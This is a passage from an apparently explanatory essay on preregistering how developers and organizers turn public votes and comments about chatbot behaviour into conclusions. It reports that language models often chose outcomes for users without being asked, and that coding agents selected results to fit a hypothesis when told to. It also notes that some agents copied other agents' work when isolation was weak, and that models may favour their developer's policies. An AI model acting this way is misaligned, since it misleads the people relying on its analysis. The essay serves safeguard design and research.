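| Chose an option when nobody was told to decide | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Chose an option when the users kept the decision | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Chose an option when the users delegated the decision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picked the highest sum, nobody told to decide: random ratings | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Picked the highest sum, nobody told to decide: film ratings | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
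| Picked the highest sum, delegated: random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Picked the highest sum, delegated: film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |
| Changed the choice when the same prompt was repeated | 8.0% | 20.4% | 10.0% |

The models almost always made the decision themselves unless the users explicitly kept it. When users did, the models nearly always explained which option each approach would favour and asked which approach to use. Under the same instruction, the models still recommended an option in 83% to 100% of cases when it was both people's favourite, so they weren't simply refusing to help.

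An organizer who switched from GPT to Claude would often get a different result from the same ratings. Nor could the organizer look up a model's usual rule and put that in the plan. GPT picked the highest sum almost every time with random ratings but only a little over half the time with film ratings. Delegation moved GPT away from the highest sum on random ratings and moved Qwen towards it. (The delegating request also asked for a short explanation, which may account for some of the shift.)

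When Du named the rule, all three models applied it correctly in every one of 1,500 trials, so the differences don't come from poor arithmetic. The repeats used 250 of the contested sets. At the rates in the table, repeating the same prompt on 50 contested choices would change about 4 of GPT's answers and 10 of Claude's. Presenting the ratings as a choice of restaurant changed 15.2% of GPT's answers, nearly twice as many as a plain repeat.

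Du, an independent researcher, tested one-off choices by two people with numerical ratings, a setting very different from a public consultation. The MovieLens users had never tried to agree on a film. A choice that matches one of the rules doesn't prove that the model followed that rule. The perfect score on named rules may not carry over to free text, since adding two numbers is much easier than judging whether two complaints are the same. The models' tendency to choose without asking seems more likely to carry over, because a request to "summarize what people want" also leaves open who decides.

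### When the labels change the conclusion

For free text, the best evidence comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 coding tasks for which human labels already existed. One was to sort open-ended answers from the British Election Study by political issue. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

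"LLM hacking" is their term for cases in which a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, even by accident. They took the result from human labels as correct and calculated the risk as

risk = ½ × (rate of false differences + rate of missed differences + rate of reversed differences)

The first rate applies when human labels show no difference, and the other two apply when they show one. For GPT-4o, the rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, which gives a risk of about 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%.

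A researcher who deliberately hacked the results, by trying all the models and prompts and keeping the most convenient combination, could have produced a false difference in 94.4% of the cases where there was none, and hidden a real difference in 98.1% of the cases where one existed. With only the seven best models, the figures were still 69.7% and 68.1%.

None of the 18 models is newer than GPT-4o and Qwen3, so current models may well make fewer mistakes. But Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which the human coders disagreed. Public comments on AI are often ambiguous, so models may make more mistakes on them than on the texts in the study.

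Better models won't remove the problem as long as they make more errors on some groups' comments than on others'. Suppose 500 young and 500 older people comment on a chatbot, and 150 in each group complain that it preaches. The model labels all the older people's comments correctly but misses 50 of the young people's complaints because they are phrased as jokes. It labels 950 of the 1,000 comments correctly, yet the report will show complaints from 30% of older people and 20% of young people. That difference is statistically significant, but it comes entirely from the model's errors. In one of the 37 tasks, Baumann and colleagues found labels that scored 93% on a common measure of accuracy and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

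### Agents that run the whole analysis

A coding agent, which writes and runs its own programs, can also do the statistics. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. Their results differed, often because of one or two choices. The choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variation in results on the trend in trading volume. The agents ran on two models from the same developer, and the two models tended to choose different measures.

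Written reviews by other agents left the spread almost unchanged. It shrank once the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. In trial runs without proper isolation, some agents had found and copied other agents' work. Agreement between agents is therefore useful evidence only if they worked separately.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run 4,946 analyses on three datasets and fixed the quantity that the agents had to estimate. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect.

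An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to look for support, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap in results but didn't close it. An organizer is less likely to get a biased answer by asking a model whether the public supports a policy than by asking it to find evidence of support.

A belief alone can have a larger effect when an agent can choose among many results. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told some agents that immigration increases support for the welfare state and others that it reduces it. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first, then diverged. In the final reports, the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers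 with opposing views. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors, and most human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw a description of the analysis each agent reported, but not the other 99 it had tried.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) also studied immigration and support for social policy, but found that a stated belief didn't detectably change the agents' estimates. The study used newer models and didn't require the agents to pick one result out of a hundred. Either difference could explain why the belief mattered less.

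When explicitly told to select results that fit the hypothesis, Claude Code concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 without the instruction, although the estimates had barely changed. The same instruction raised the count for OpenAI's Codex only from 3 to 5. Twelve of the 20 Claude Code runs with the instruction stated no criterion for calling the hypothesis supported, and at least ten of those twelve called it supported. A plan for public input that doesn't define terms like "broadly agree" would leave a model just as free to decide what counts as agreement.

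### Do models favour their own policies?

In these experiments the researchers supplied the belief or the pressure. None of the experiments gave a model public comments about its own behaviour and measured whether it played down the criticism. Gao and Xiao's agents did show preferences that nobody had assigned, but these were about how to measure a market. The evidence that models favour their own positions when they analyse public input is therefore weak, and the main reasons to guard against this are how models are trained and how little effort the safeguards take.

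Before the real answers arrive, an organizer can test whether the model's summaries favour its current behaviour. Suppose the model currently gives political opinions when users ask. The organizer writes 100 mock comments, 60 asking it to stop and 40 asking it to continue, and a second set with the numbers reversed. If the model summarizes the first set as "views were mixed" and the second as "most participants support the current approach", its summaries favour the status quo. The test should cover several topics, because uneven treatment on one could be chance. It can't show whether the model favours its own policy or one side of the argument, but either would be a reason not to let it write the summary.

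### Naming the rule

The simplest safeguard is to have the model apply a rule instead of choosing one. The organizer can rewrite each instruction to remove most of the model's choice.

| Job | Delegates the choice | Names the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Remove irrelevant statements. | Reject a statement only if it is not about how an AI system should behave. Give the reason. |
| Merging | Combine similar statements. | Merge two statements only if any response that satisfies one also satisfies the other. Keep the earlier wording. |
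| Coding | Identify the main themes. | Assign each answer to every theme in the attached list that fits, or to "other". |
| Summary | Summarize what people want. | List all themes in order of the share of participants who raised them, with percentages. |
| Comparison with a rulebook | Say whether the public agrees with the rules. | For each pair of responses, say which one the attached rule favours, or "neither". |
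| Analysis code | Find the points of consensus. | Run the attached code without changes. |

A fixed list of themes can miss what nobody expected. The organizer could draft the list from a random tenth of the answers and apply it to the rest. If more than, say, 10% of the answers end up under "other", people should read those and report any new themes separately.

Registering the statistical code is safer than registering a description of it. When given the original code, both agents in a test by Alizadeh and colleagues reproduced a published study's coefficients exactly. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1%, partly because the study didn't mention four decisions about whom to include and how to code their answers. Lists of choices have similar gaps. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses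 didn't fit their fixed list of decisions. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) concludes from 221 tasks based on 54 papers that agents are becoming reliable at running existing code.

If an agent has to write the code, the organizer can divide the work among four agents, as Gao and Xiao did after their first experiment. The first lists the possible choices, the second decides which are valid before any results exist, the third runs the analysis and the fourth checks it.

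### Fixing prompts, settings and repeats

The plan should give the exact model version, the full prompts and all settings, including temperature, which controls how random the output is. It should also specify how many answers the model receives at once and in what order.

A model's output can also depend on who writes the prompts. In a pilot with one model and 50 dilemmas about street design, Mushkani compared a prompt by a single author with prompts that community groups had contributed. The model proposed a compromise in 24% of cases with the single author's prompt and in 48% to 52% with the community groups' prompts. The pilot is too small to show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but it is a good reason to have people with opposing views check the prompts before the organizer registers them.

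Identical settings don't guarantee identical output, and *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends many runs of each task. With five runs, the organizer can use the label the model gives most often. If the model labels a comment correctly on 80% of runs, the majority of five will be correct 94% of the time, but if it labels the comment wrongly on 80% of runs, the majority will be wrong just as often. Repeats reduce random variation but don't correct consistent errors, so the organizer still needs to compare the labels with human judgement.

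### Checking the model against people

Before the model codes all the answers, two people who don't work for the organizer should code a random sample, perhaps 300 answers, without seeing the model's labels. The plan states the pass mark in advance. Overall accuracy isn't enough, as the preachy chatbot example shows, so the organizer could also require the model's figure for each main theme to be within three percentage points of the human figure, both overall and in any subgroup the report will mention. Small subgroups would need a larger sample.

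Another check is whether the model's errors favour current policy. Suppose it mislabels 32 of the 300 answers, making 24 look more favourable to current policy and 8 less favourable. The model should fail despite being 89% accurate, because a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if errors in both directions were equally likely.

The organizer also has to state in the plan what happens if the model fails the test. If the organizer keeps adjusting the prompt until the model passes on the same 300 answers, the test loses its value, so each new attempt needs a fresh sample.

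People could also do the coding themselves. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels alone kept false differences to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers filled in the rest with uncorrected model labels, but small samples missed more real differences. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of error fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. Many consultations have only about a thousand participants, so paying people to read every answer may be the better choice.

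### Hiding the stake and adding a second model

Analysts should not tell the model which answers match current policy, who commissioned the analysis or what result anyone expects. When using a model to code the 18,000 responses, Du gave the model only the request and the response, not which system had written the response or which option each rule favoured. Human coders then checked 270 responses and agreed with the model on 98.5% to 100% of the main judgements.

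Hiding the policy works less well when a model analyses comments about itself, because it may recognize the behaviour its developer trained into it. A model from another developer, given the same answers and prompts, provides a partial check. The two may share assumptions from similar training data, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. Their disagreements are more useful because they show which answers people should read. The plan should assign the final decision on these answers to someone who doesn't know which model gave which label, and the report should include both models' original figures.

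### Keeping the record

Developers change and retire models, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the analysis a year later. The organizer should therefore save every prompt, input and raw output, with the model version and date, and publish as much as it can without violating anyone's privacy. Mushkani recommends a similar log for the prompts that public bodies use to combine views, and Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose prompts just as they disclose code and data. The analysis is easier to repeat if the model's weights are openly available, because outsiders can keep a copy and run it themselves.

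The log has to include runs that the organizer didn't use. An analysis by one of Miao and colleagues' agents cost about $1.68, so an organizer could run a hundred for less than $200 and publish only the one it liked best, without readers knowing. A developer that analyses public input with its own model can run it privately as often as it likes. If an outside body ran the registered analysis and kept the log, the developer could still run private trials, but it couldn't choose which run to publish.

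## Writing the plan and locking it before the results

No organizer of a public input process on AI behaviour is known to have registered the aggregation rules before seeing the results. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The Google DeepMind team had 746 Americans help divide budgets between AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion with AI agents, by having an agent speak for them, or by being interviewed by a single model that then wrote the budget. The team filed a plan with AsPredicted, an online registry, but the plan's three hypotheses were about which method people would find more satisfying and fair, not about how to turn their budgets into a finding about what the public wants.

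The three hypotheses also didn't specify which of several reasonable measures of satisfaction to use for the headline result. Anthis and colleagues report that having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion. That figure matches the results of the questionnaire people filled in after each method (an effect of 0.26 out of 0.38). The ratings in which people compared all three methods would give about 58%, and the ratings during each method 40%.

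### One programme, two opposite stories

*Reshaping Institutions* (2012), by the development economists Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, shows how much an organizer can do with this kind of freedom. It evaluated a programme in Sierra Leone that gave villages grants of about $4,667 and pushed them to include women and young adults in decisions. A computer randomly chose 118 villages for the programme and 118 for comparison. One of the programme's goals was to make village institutions more democratic. There is no standard measure of that, so the researchers collected many. In total they listed 334 outcomes, including economic ones.

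They then used their own data to tell two false stories, one with six outcomes and the other with seven. The table shows three outcomes from each.

| Story | Outcome | Comparison villages | Difference in programme villages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions grew weaker | Everybody had an equal say in using a gift to the village | 51% | −11 |
| | The village could show researchers the gift | 84% | −12 |
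| | Respondent voted in the local election | 85% | −4 |
| Institutions grew stronger | Someone took minutes at the last village meeting | 30% | +14 |
| | Respondent belongs to a women's group | 24% | +6 |
| | Respondent agrees that young people can be good leaders | 76% | +4 |

One explanation for the first story is that constant meetings wore villagers out and put them off politics. Nine of the 13 differences are significant at the 5% level and the other four at 10%. But the researchers had registered which outcomes belonged to which hypothesis and how to average them. When they followed that plan and corrected for the number of tests, none of the nine hypotheses about institutions had a statistically significant result. The programme did improve local infrastructure and household finances.

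An organizer with 300 statements has similar freedom, and could probably find six agreed statements that praise a chatbot and six that condemn it.

In 2005, before the programme began, Casey and colleagues had also agreed their hypotheses with its staff. Otherwise its managers or funders could have responded to a disappointing result by claiming they had been aiming at something else. The researchers were particularly wary of "social capital", which the staff wanted to improve, because the term was vague enough to allow such a claim. "Broad public support" for a model's behaviour is just as vague.

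A World Bank evaluation of the same programme had no registered plan and found more positive effects. *A pre-analysis plan example*, teaching material from the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS), presents this difference as a reason to register, but acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether selective reporting was involved. Its author also co-wrote the registered study.

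### The procedure

1. List every aggregation choice. Start with a raw vote, follow it to the sentence in the final report, and write down each point where a competent analyst might do something else. To check the list, give it to two analysts with the same invented votes. If they get different results, a choice is missing.
2. Run a pilot with separate people, perhaps 100, whose votes never count towards the result. The pilot shows how long voting takes, which statements people misread and how often moderators disagree. If the organizer counted these votes, it would have fitted the rules to part of its own data.
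3. Test the code on simulated votes. The organizer invents participants whose opinions it knows, then checks whether the code finds them.
4. Write the plan, with the code attached. It should include a draft of the final report with blanks for the numbers, because a headline is much harder to bend if its wording already exists.
5. Deposit the plan with a third-party registry before the first vote. Casey and colleagues filed theirs while staff were still entering the survey data, and advise others to file before data collection starts.
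6. Collect the data and stop at the registered time. Polis pages often stay open after the event, and Gelauff found 24 conversations with stray votes more than 1,000 days after the start.
7. Run the registered code on a frozen copy of the votes and publish everything it produces.
8. Report every departure from the plan, with the date, the reason, whether anyone had seen the votes, and the result with and without the change.

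Mistakes in steps 2 and 3 can go unnoticed until later. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, predicted when groups of 32 language-model agents would stop agreeing on wrong answers. The prediction failed in 1,414 trial runs, mainly because the claims in the preliminary tests had made the model lean towards the correct answer more strongly than the claims in the experiment did. An organizer could make the same mistake by using a pilot with unusually easy statements to set a limit on passes.

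The second problem was that the prediction concerned where the groups would eventually settle, but the registered test measured them after eight rounds of discussion. A simulation of those rounds showed that near the predicted turning point, the test would have rejected the theory even if it had been right. Trying the criterion on simulated data and adjusting it before registration would have prevented this.

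Casey and colleagues regret not naming one version of their main analysis as primary (step 4). Their plan allowed several, such as comparing villages or individuals. These versions happened to agree. They also split one hypothesis and added two, the second while writing the paper. They disclosed these changes and printed the results with and without the last addition, which is a good model for step 8.

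### Passed, failed or undecided

Suppose 60 of 80 voters agree with a statement and the threshold is 70%. The observed agreement is 75%, but another 80 people might well have produced 68%. A Wilson interval gives the range of true agreement that is reasonably compatible with the votes. If *n* people voted and a share *p* agreed, its ends are

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

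where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 60 out of 80, the interval runs from 64.5% to 83.2%. It includes 70%, so these votes can't show whether the statement is above or below the threshold.

The plan therefore needs three verdicts. A statement passes if the whole interval is above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. With a 70% threshold, the verdicts are as follows.

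| Votes on the statement | Passes with at least | Fails with at most |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 agreements (85.0%) | 22 agreements (55.0%) |
| 80 | 65 (81.3%) | 47 (58.8%) |
| 120 | 94 (78.3%) | 74 (61.7%) |
| 200 | 153 (76.5%) | 127 (63.5%) |
| 1,000 | 729 (72.9%) | 671 (67.1%) |

The median Polis conversation in Gelauff's data collected 78.9 votes per statement. With that many votes, statements with between about 60% and 80% agreement can't be reliably classed as agreed or not agreed, so sorting every statement into one of those two groups implies more precision than the data support.

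Fukushima also registered a middle category. A group counted as correct if at least 60% of its agents ended up with the right answer, wrong if at most 40% did, and undecided in between. Under some conditions, more than a quarter of the runs were undecided, and a two-way rule would have classified each of them as correct or wrong.

A Wilson interval doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample, so an organizer who recruits volunteers should write "participants" in the conclusions and not "Americans".

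### A model plan for 1,000 people and 300 statements

The plan below is for a developer that wants to know how its chatbot should behave and has hired an outside organizer. In the first week, 500 people write statements. In the third week, another 1,000 people vote on them. Separating the two stages lets the organizer finish moderating and rewording the statements before anyone votes, but it gives up one of Polis's main attractions, which is that voters can add statements of their own.

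Each voter sees the same 20 background statements and 60 others drawn at random from the list of 300. Each of the 300 statements gets about 200 votes. In Gelauff's data, the median participant in conversations with short lists cast 33 votes in 226 seconds. At that pace, 80 votes take about nine minutes.

1. Two coders read every submitted statement separately. They don't know who wrote it or how the chatbot currently behaves. They may reject it only if it is abusive, reveals private information, makes no sense, or is not about how an AI system or its developer should behave. Being infeasible is not a reason. The organizer removes a statement only if both coders reject it.
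2. The coders merge two statements only if any behaviour that satisfies one also satisfies the other. They keep the earlier wording and correct nothing but spelling. If more than 300 statements remain, the organizer draws 300 by lot. Nobody rewords a statement after voting opens, including when the developer turns it into a rule for the model.
3. Voting lasts 14 days. The organizer excludes anyone who casts all 80 votes in under two minutes.
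4. A pass counts as a vote. But a statement that would otherwise fail is undecided if more than 25% of its voters passed.
5. The code forms two groups with *k*-means, using only the background statements. It tries 100 random starting points, with a registered seed for the random numbers, and keeps the solution with the smallest total squared distance.
6. A statement's score is its agreement rate in the group that agrees less. The threshold is 70%, with at least 50 votes from each group.
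7. A statement passes if the 95% Wilson interval is above 70% in both groups. It fails if the interval is below 70% in either group. Otherwise it is undecided.
8. Only a statement that passes is a conclusion. The summary gives the number of statements with each verdict and lists all those that passed, in order of score. The full report lists the rest.

Organizers could reasonably disagree with several of these rules. The first rule favours inclusion, so voters will see some weak statements. The alternative is to let either coder reject a statement, which would give each of them a veto over the public's agenda.

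The organizer should also check in the pilot that the coders understand the criteria in the same way. Simple agreement is misleading when they accept nearly everything. If each accepts 90% of statements at random, they will still agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such coders who agree on 90% of statements have a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44. The organizer could require a kappa of at least 0.7 and rewrite the criteria if the coders fall short.

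Everyone answers all the background statements, so using them to form the groups avoids the guesswork about missing votes in Polis. But like seeds, these statements influence the grouping, so the organizer could ask two outsiders with opposing views on AI to write ten each. If the resulting groups have little to do with opinions on chatbots, both groups will vote much like the whole sample, and the main drawback is less precision.

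Using only two groups may miss a third body of opinion, but with more groups, each gets fewer votes per statement and more statements end up undecided. Rule 6 scores each statement by the level of agreement in the group that agrees least, as Remesh does.

The minimum number of votes is necessary even though small numbers of votes already produce wide intervals. If ten people vote and all ten agree, the interval starts at 72.2%, and the statement would pass without the minimum.

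A 70% threshold can reject a statement even when true agreement is above 70% in both groups. Suppose the groups contain 60% and 40% of the participants, so a typical statement gets 120 votes from one and 80 from the other. If true agreement is 80% in both groups, the statement passes only about a third of the time. At 85% it passes about 85% of the time, and at 90% almost always. The organizer can learn this by simulating votes before registration, while it can still lower the threshold or recruit more people. But the threshold shouldn't be too low. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from others drew more agreement than disagreement, so a rule that required only that would pass most of the list.

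### A result the developer might not like

The developer should agree to a primary result that could embarrass it. In this plan, that result is the number of agreed statements that the current model violates. The registered draft already contains the first sentences of the report: "Participants agreed on __ of 300 statements. The current model violates __ of them."

To fill in the second blank, two people outside the company, without access to the model, each write ten test prompts for every statement that passed. The organizer runs the prompts on the model version named in the plan. Two raters judge the responses, and a third settles disagreements. The model counts as violating a statement if at least 4 of the 20 responses break it. A model that breaks a statement 5% of the time would reach that threshold in fewer than 2% of tests, while one that breaks it 30% of the time would reach it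 in about 89%.

Some statements, such as "AI should serve the common good", are too broad to test this way. The raters mark these statements as untestable before seeing any responses, and the report includes a count of them.

A high count might make a company look bad for behaviour it has good reasons to keep, but the company can publish those reasons next to the count. Without a fixed primary result, the company could lead its report with the agreed statements that its model already follows, without saying anything false.

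### What the developer promises to do

The adoption rule needs an entry for every verdict, or the developer can decide afterwards what an undecided statement means.

| Result | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Passed, and the model complies | Keeps the behaviour, or announces any change 30 days ahead and explains it |
| Passed, and the model violates it | Changes the model within six months, or publishes a refusal with reasons and the name of the person who decided |
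| Passed, but untestable | Publishes within three months what it thinks the statement requires |
| Undecided | Does not claim public support for either side |
| Failed | Does not claim public support for the statement |

A failed statement is not a vote for its opposite, which might fail too.

Before the vote, the developer also lists any limits on what it will adopt, as OpenAI could have done for tailored political content. Participants should still vote on statements that go beyond these limits, because the public may want to know how many people disagree with the limits.

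A stricter rule would oblige the developer to adopt everything that passes. This would be a more credible promise, but few companies would make it without first narrowing the questions. It would also let a thousand people who each spent nine minutes voting override a safety measure they had no time to study. For an online vote, it seems more sensible to require the developer to adopt each result or explain why it didn't. A binding promise is easier to justify for an assembly that has studied one question for several weekends.

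### Rules for foreseeable trouble

Casey and colleagues dropped two survey questions after finding that fewer than 1% of villagers could answer them. They later wrote that it might have been better to set a rule for this in advance. An organizer can write many such rules before voting starts.

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 people have voted by the closing date | Extend voting once, by seven days, and use whatever number has voted by then |
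| The smaller group contains less than a quarter of participants | Judge statements by overall agreement, and print the smaller group's figures next to each verdict |
| A statement gets fewer than 150 votes | Call it undecided and check how the software chose which statements to show |
| A statement contains an error that changes its meaning | Leave it in place, and withdraw it after voting only if both coders agree to do so without seeing its votes |
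| A major news event about AI occurs during voting | Continue, and also report the votes before and after it separately |
| The developer releases a new model | Test the registered version for the primary result, and report the new one separately |
| The registered code contains an error | Correct it, and publish both versions and both results |
| No statement passes | Report that none passed, and keep the threshold |

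With 1,000 voters and equal chances, a statement would almost never get fewer than 150 votes by luck, so this rule would catch a fault like the one that changed how Polis chose statements for about sixteen months. The rule about news events would have been useful in Austin, where most of the residents who answered the budget exercise did so after the killing of George Floyd.

The rules can't cover every problem. For the rest, the organizer can name someone in the plan who doesn't work for the developer and will decide without seeing the votes.

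### Who may see the votes, and when

Polis updates its results as votes arrive, so organizers can easily break a plan without changing the analysis. Gelauff points out that organizers choose who hears about a conversation and when to send reminders. An organizer who sees that a statement is just short of the threshold could send a reminder to the mailing list whose members are most likely to support it.

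Watching the votes come in also makes it tempting to stop early. If true agreement is exactly 70%, a single check after 200 votes will wrongly pass a statement about 2.5% of the time. An organizer who checks after every 20 votes and stops as soon as the statement passes will make this mistake several times as often.

The plan should therefore state who has access to what until the registered code has run.

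| Person | Access during voting |
|---|---|
| Participant | Their own votes |
| Recruiter | How many people have finished, by age, gender and region |
| Organizer | The number of votes on each statement, and error reports |
| Developer | Nothing |
| Independent data keeper | All votes |

The data keeper deals with abuse and technical faults and logs every intervention. Afterwards, everyone, including the developer, gets the results at the same time. If the voting software can't hide live results from its administrator, the data keeper should hold the administrator account.

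Participants lose the feedback Polis normally gives them about where they stand in relation to others, which may well be a reason to take part. An organizer could show people the map after their last vote, but some would post it online, where later voters and the developer would see it. For a vote that is supposed to produce firm conclusions, it seems reasonable to have participants wait two weeks for the map.

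The organizer also needs to keep its own dated record of settings and decisions. Polis exports show each statement's final moderation status but usually not when a moderator accepted or rejected it, so without that record outsiders can't check whether a decision came before or after the votes.

### A registry or a file of one's own

Fukushima wrote each prediction and its criteria to a file before collecting the data, and recorded the time and a hash of the file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so changing a single character produces a different code. Fukushima acknowledges the limits of this method, describing the files as "local records, not a third-party registry".

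The limit matters because the same person controls the file, the hash and the recorded date, and so could rewrite the plan after seeing the results, compute a new hash and backdate both. Nothing suggests that Fukushima did this, and someone faking a plan would be unlikely to include a main prediction that failed. But a company that reports a favourable result from its own files can't offer readers that reassurance.

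A third-party registry records the filing date and prevents the organizer from quietly replacing the plan. Filing takes little extra work once the plan exists. An organizer can also publish the plan's hash somewhere it doesn't control, such as a newspaper, and release the file later. This proves that the file existed by the publication date, but not that it was the only one. The organizer could publish the hashes of five plans in five places and later reveal only the plan that gave the best result. It could also file several plans with a registry, but these would be easier to notice because they would appear under one name on a public list.

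The plan doesn't have to be public from the start. Casey and colleagues discuss keeping plans private until publication so that rivals can't copy them, but think releasing them earlier makes the process more credible. In a public vote, the greater risk is that campaigners learn the exact threshold and organize to reach it. An organizer who invites a random sample can publish the plan immediately, since campaigners can't choose who votes. If anyone can vote, it may be better for the registry to keep the plan sealed until voting closes.

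### Leaving room for surprises

Many people who organize deliberation will find this too rigid. They ask the public because they don't know what it will say, and a good process can turn up a concern that nobody had thought to ask about. A plan that fixes everything beforehand may have no place for that concern.

But the plan fixes only the rules for turning statements into conclusions, so participants could write 300 statements that the developer never expected and the same rules would apply to all of them. The objection is stronger for patterns in the votes. Suppose an analyst notices that people under 30 reject an agreed statement about romantic chatbots, and nobody had planned to look at age. This could be the most important finding of the exercise, but with several age groups to compare on 300 statements, it could also be chance.

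The organizer should publish such a finding under the label "exploratory", say how many comparisons it made, and leave the finding out of the list of conclusions. It can then register a rule for what would confirm the finding and put the question to a few hundred new people.

If there is no money for a second round, the organizer can randomly set aside half of the participants at the start. Analysts explore the other half's data freely, register the patterns they want to test, and then test them on the half set aside. The smaller sample makes the results less precise. Overall agreement needs to reach 79% to clear a 70% threshold with 100 votes per statement, compared with 76.5% with 200.

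Casey and colleagues faced the same conflict. They worried that following a plan to the letter would stifle learning and discourage researchers from using plans at all, so they accept some flexibility, provided researchers record exactly what they had specified and when, and release the data. For a public vote on AI behaviour, this compromise seems right for the exploratory findings. It is too lenient for the primary result and the adoption rule, because the developer has a stake in the outcome and most readers will never compare the final report with the plan.

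## Registered reports: review before the results exist

An organizer can register an unfair plan. Suppose a developer's plan counts a demand for change as agreed only if 80% of every opinion group supports it, while a statement describing the model's current behaviour needs a simple majority of all voters. If both kinds get 65% support in every group, the developer will report that the public endorses the model and wants no changes. A registry would date and store this plan, and nobody there would ask why the thresholds differ.

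In a registered report, outside experts ask such questions while the organizer can still change the plan.

### Two rounds of review

The *Guide for Reviewers* from PCI Registered Reports, a non-profit platform run by researchers, sets out the procedure. The platform organizes the reviews and leaves publication to journals and preprint servers.

At Stage 1, the authors submit their question, methods, analysis plan and any pilot data. Reviewers check whether the study can answer the question, and whether the plan is detailed enough for others to repeat and to rule out undisclosed choices. They usually ask for changes. Once they and the editor are satisfied, the study receives acceptance in principle, a promise to accept the finished report whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. The platform then registers the plan.

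Reviewers also look for quality checks that don't depend on the main result. The guide's example is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to search for signs of life on Earth, where the answer was already known. In a public vote, the organizer could include one statement that AI must always admit to being a machine and another that it may pretend to be human. If more than, say, 15% of participants agree with both, too many people are clicking without reading, and the organizer draws no conclusions from the vote.

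The authors then collect their data and return for Stage 2. The reviewers compare the report with the plan and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They can't reject a study because its results are dull or unwelcome, or because they have new doubts about the method. If they notice a flaw they missed at Stage 1, they can usually only ask the authors to discuss it. This protects authors from reviewers who dislike the results, but it makes the mistakes of a careless Stage 1 review hard to correct.

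Preregistration alone doesn't include a Stage 2 check that researchers followed their plans, and they often depart from them. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis of 92 published studies with preregistered plans, which found that only 15 had followed them fully. It is less clear how strict Stage 2 reviewers are. In a review of the format's first decade, Chambers and Tzavella (2022) give a Stage 2 rejection rate of zero at three journals where Chambers edits registered reports. Either researchers there kept to their plans and corrected any lapses, or the editors were lenient.

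### Fewer positive results

Most of the evidence on registered reports comes from psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

Authors choose whether to write a registered report, so early review may not have caused the whole difference. Careful researchers may prefer the format, and might have reported their failures anyway. Others may use it for riskier ideas, because a journal will publish the study even if the idea fails. According to Chambers and Tzavella, about half the hypotheses in registered reports come from replications, and researchers often repeat studies whose results they doubt.

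Some arithmetic suggests that these explanations aren't enough. Suppose a share *h* of the tested hypotheses is true, studies detect a true effect with probability *w*, and 5% of tests of false hypotheses succeed by chance. If authors report everything, the share of positive results is

*h* × *w* + (1 − *h*) × 0.05

With *w* at 90%, a demanding standard, a rate of 44% means that about 46% of the hypotheses are true. But no value of *h* produces 96%, since the rate would reach only 90% even if every hypothesis were true. Self-selection therefore can't easily explain why ordinary articles have so few negative results, though it may well explain why registered reports have so many.

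The difference is smaller in sport science. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found support for 54% of hypotheses in registered reports and 79% in ordinary articles from the same journals and years, a statistically significant difference. When they counted only the first hypothesis in each paper, the rates were 70% and 86%, and the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level. They found only ten registered reports, which contained 41 hypotheses. Hypotheses in the same paper often succeed or fail together, so those 41 provide less information than 41 separate studies would.

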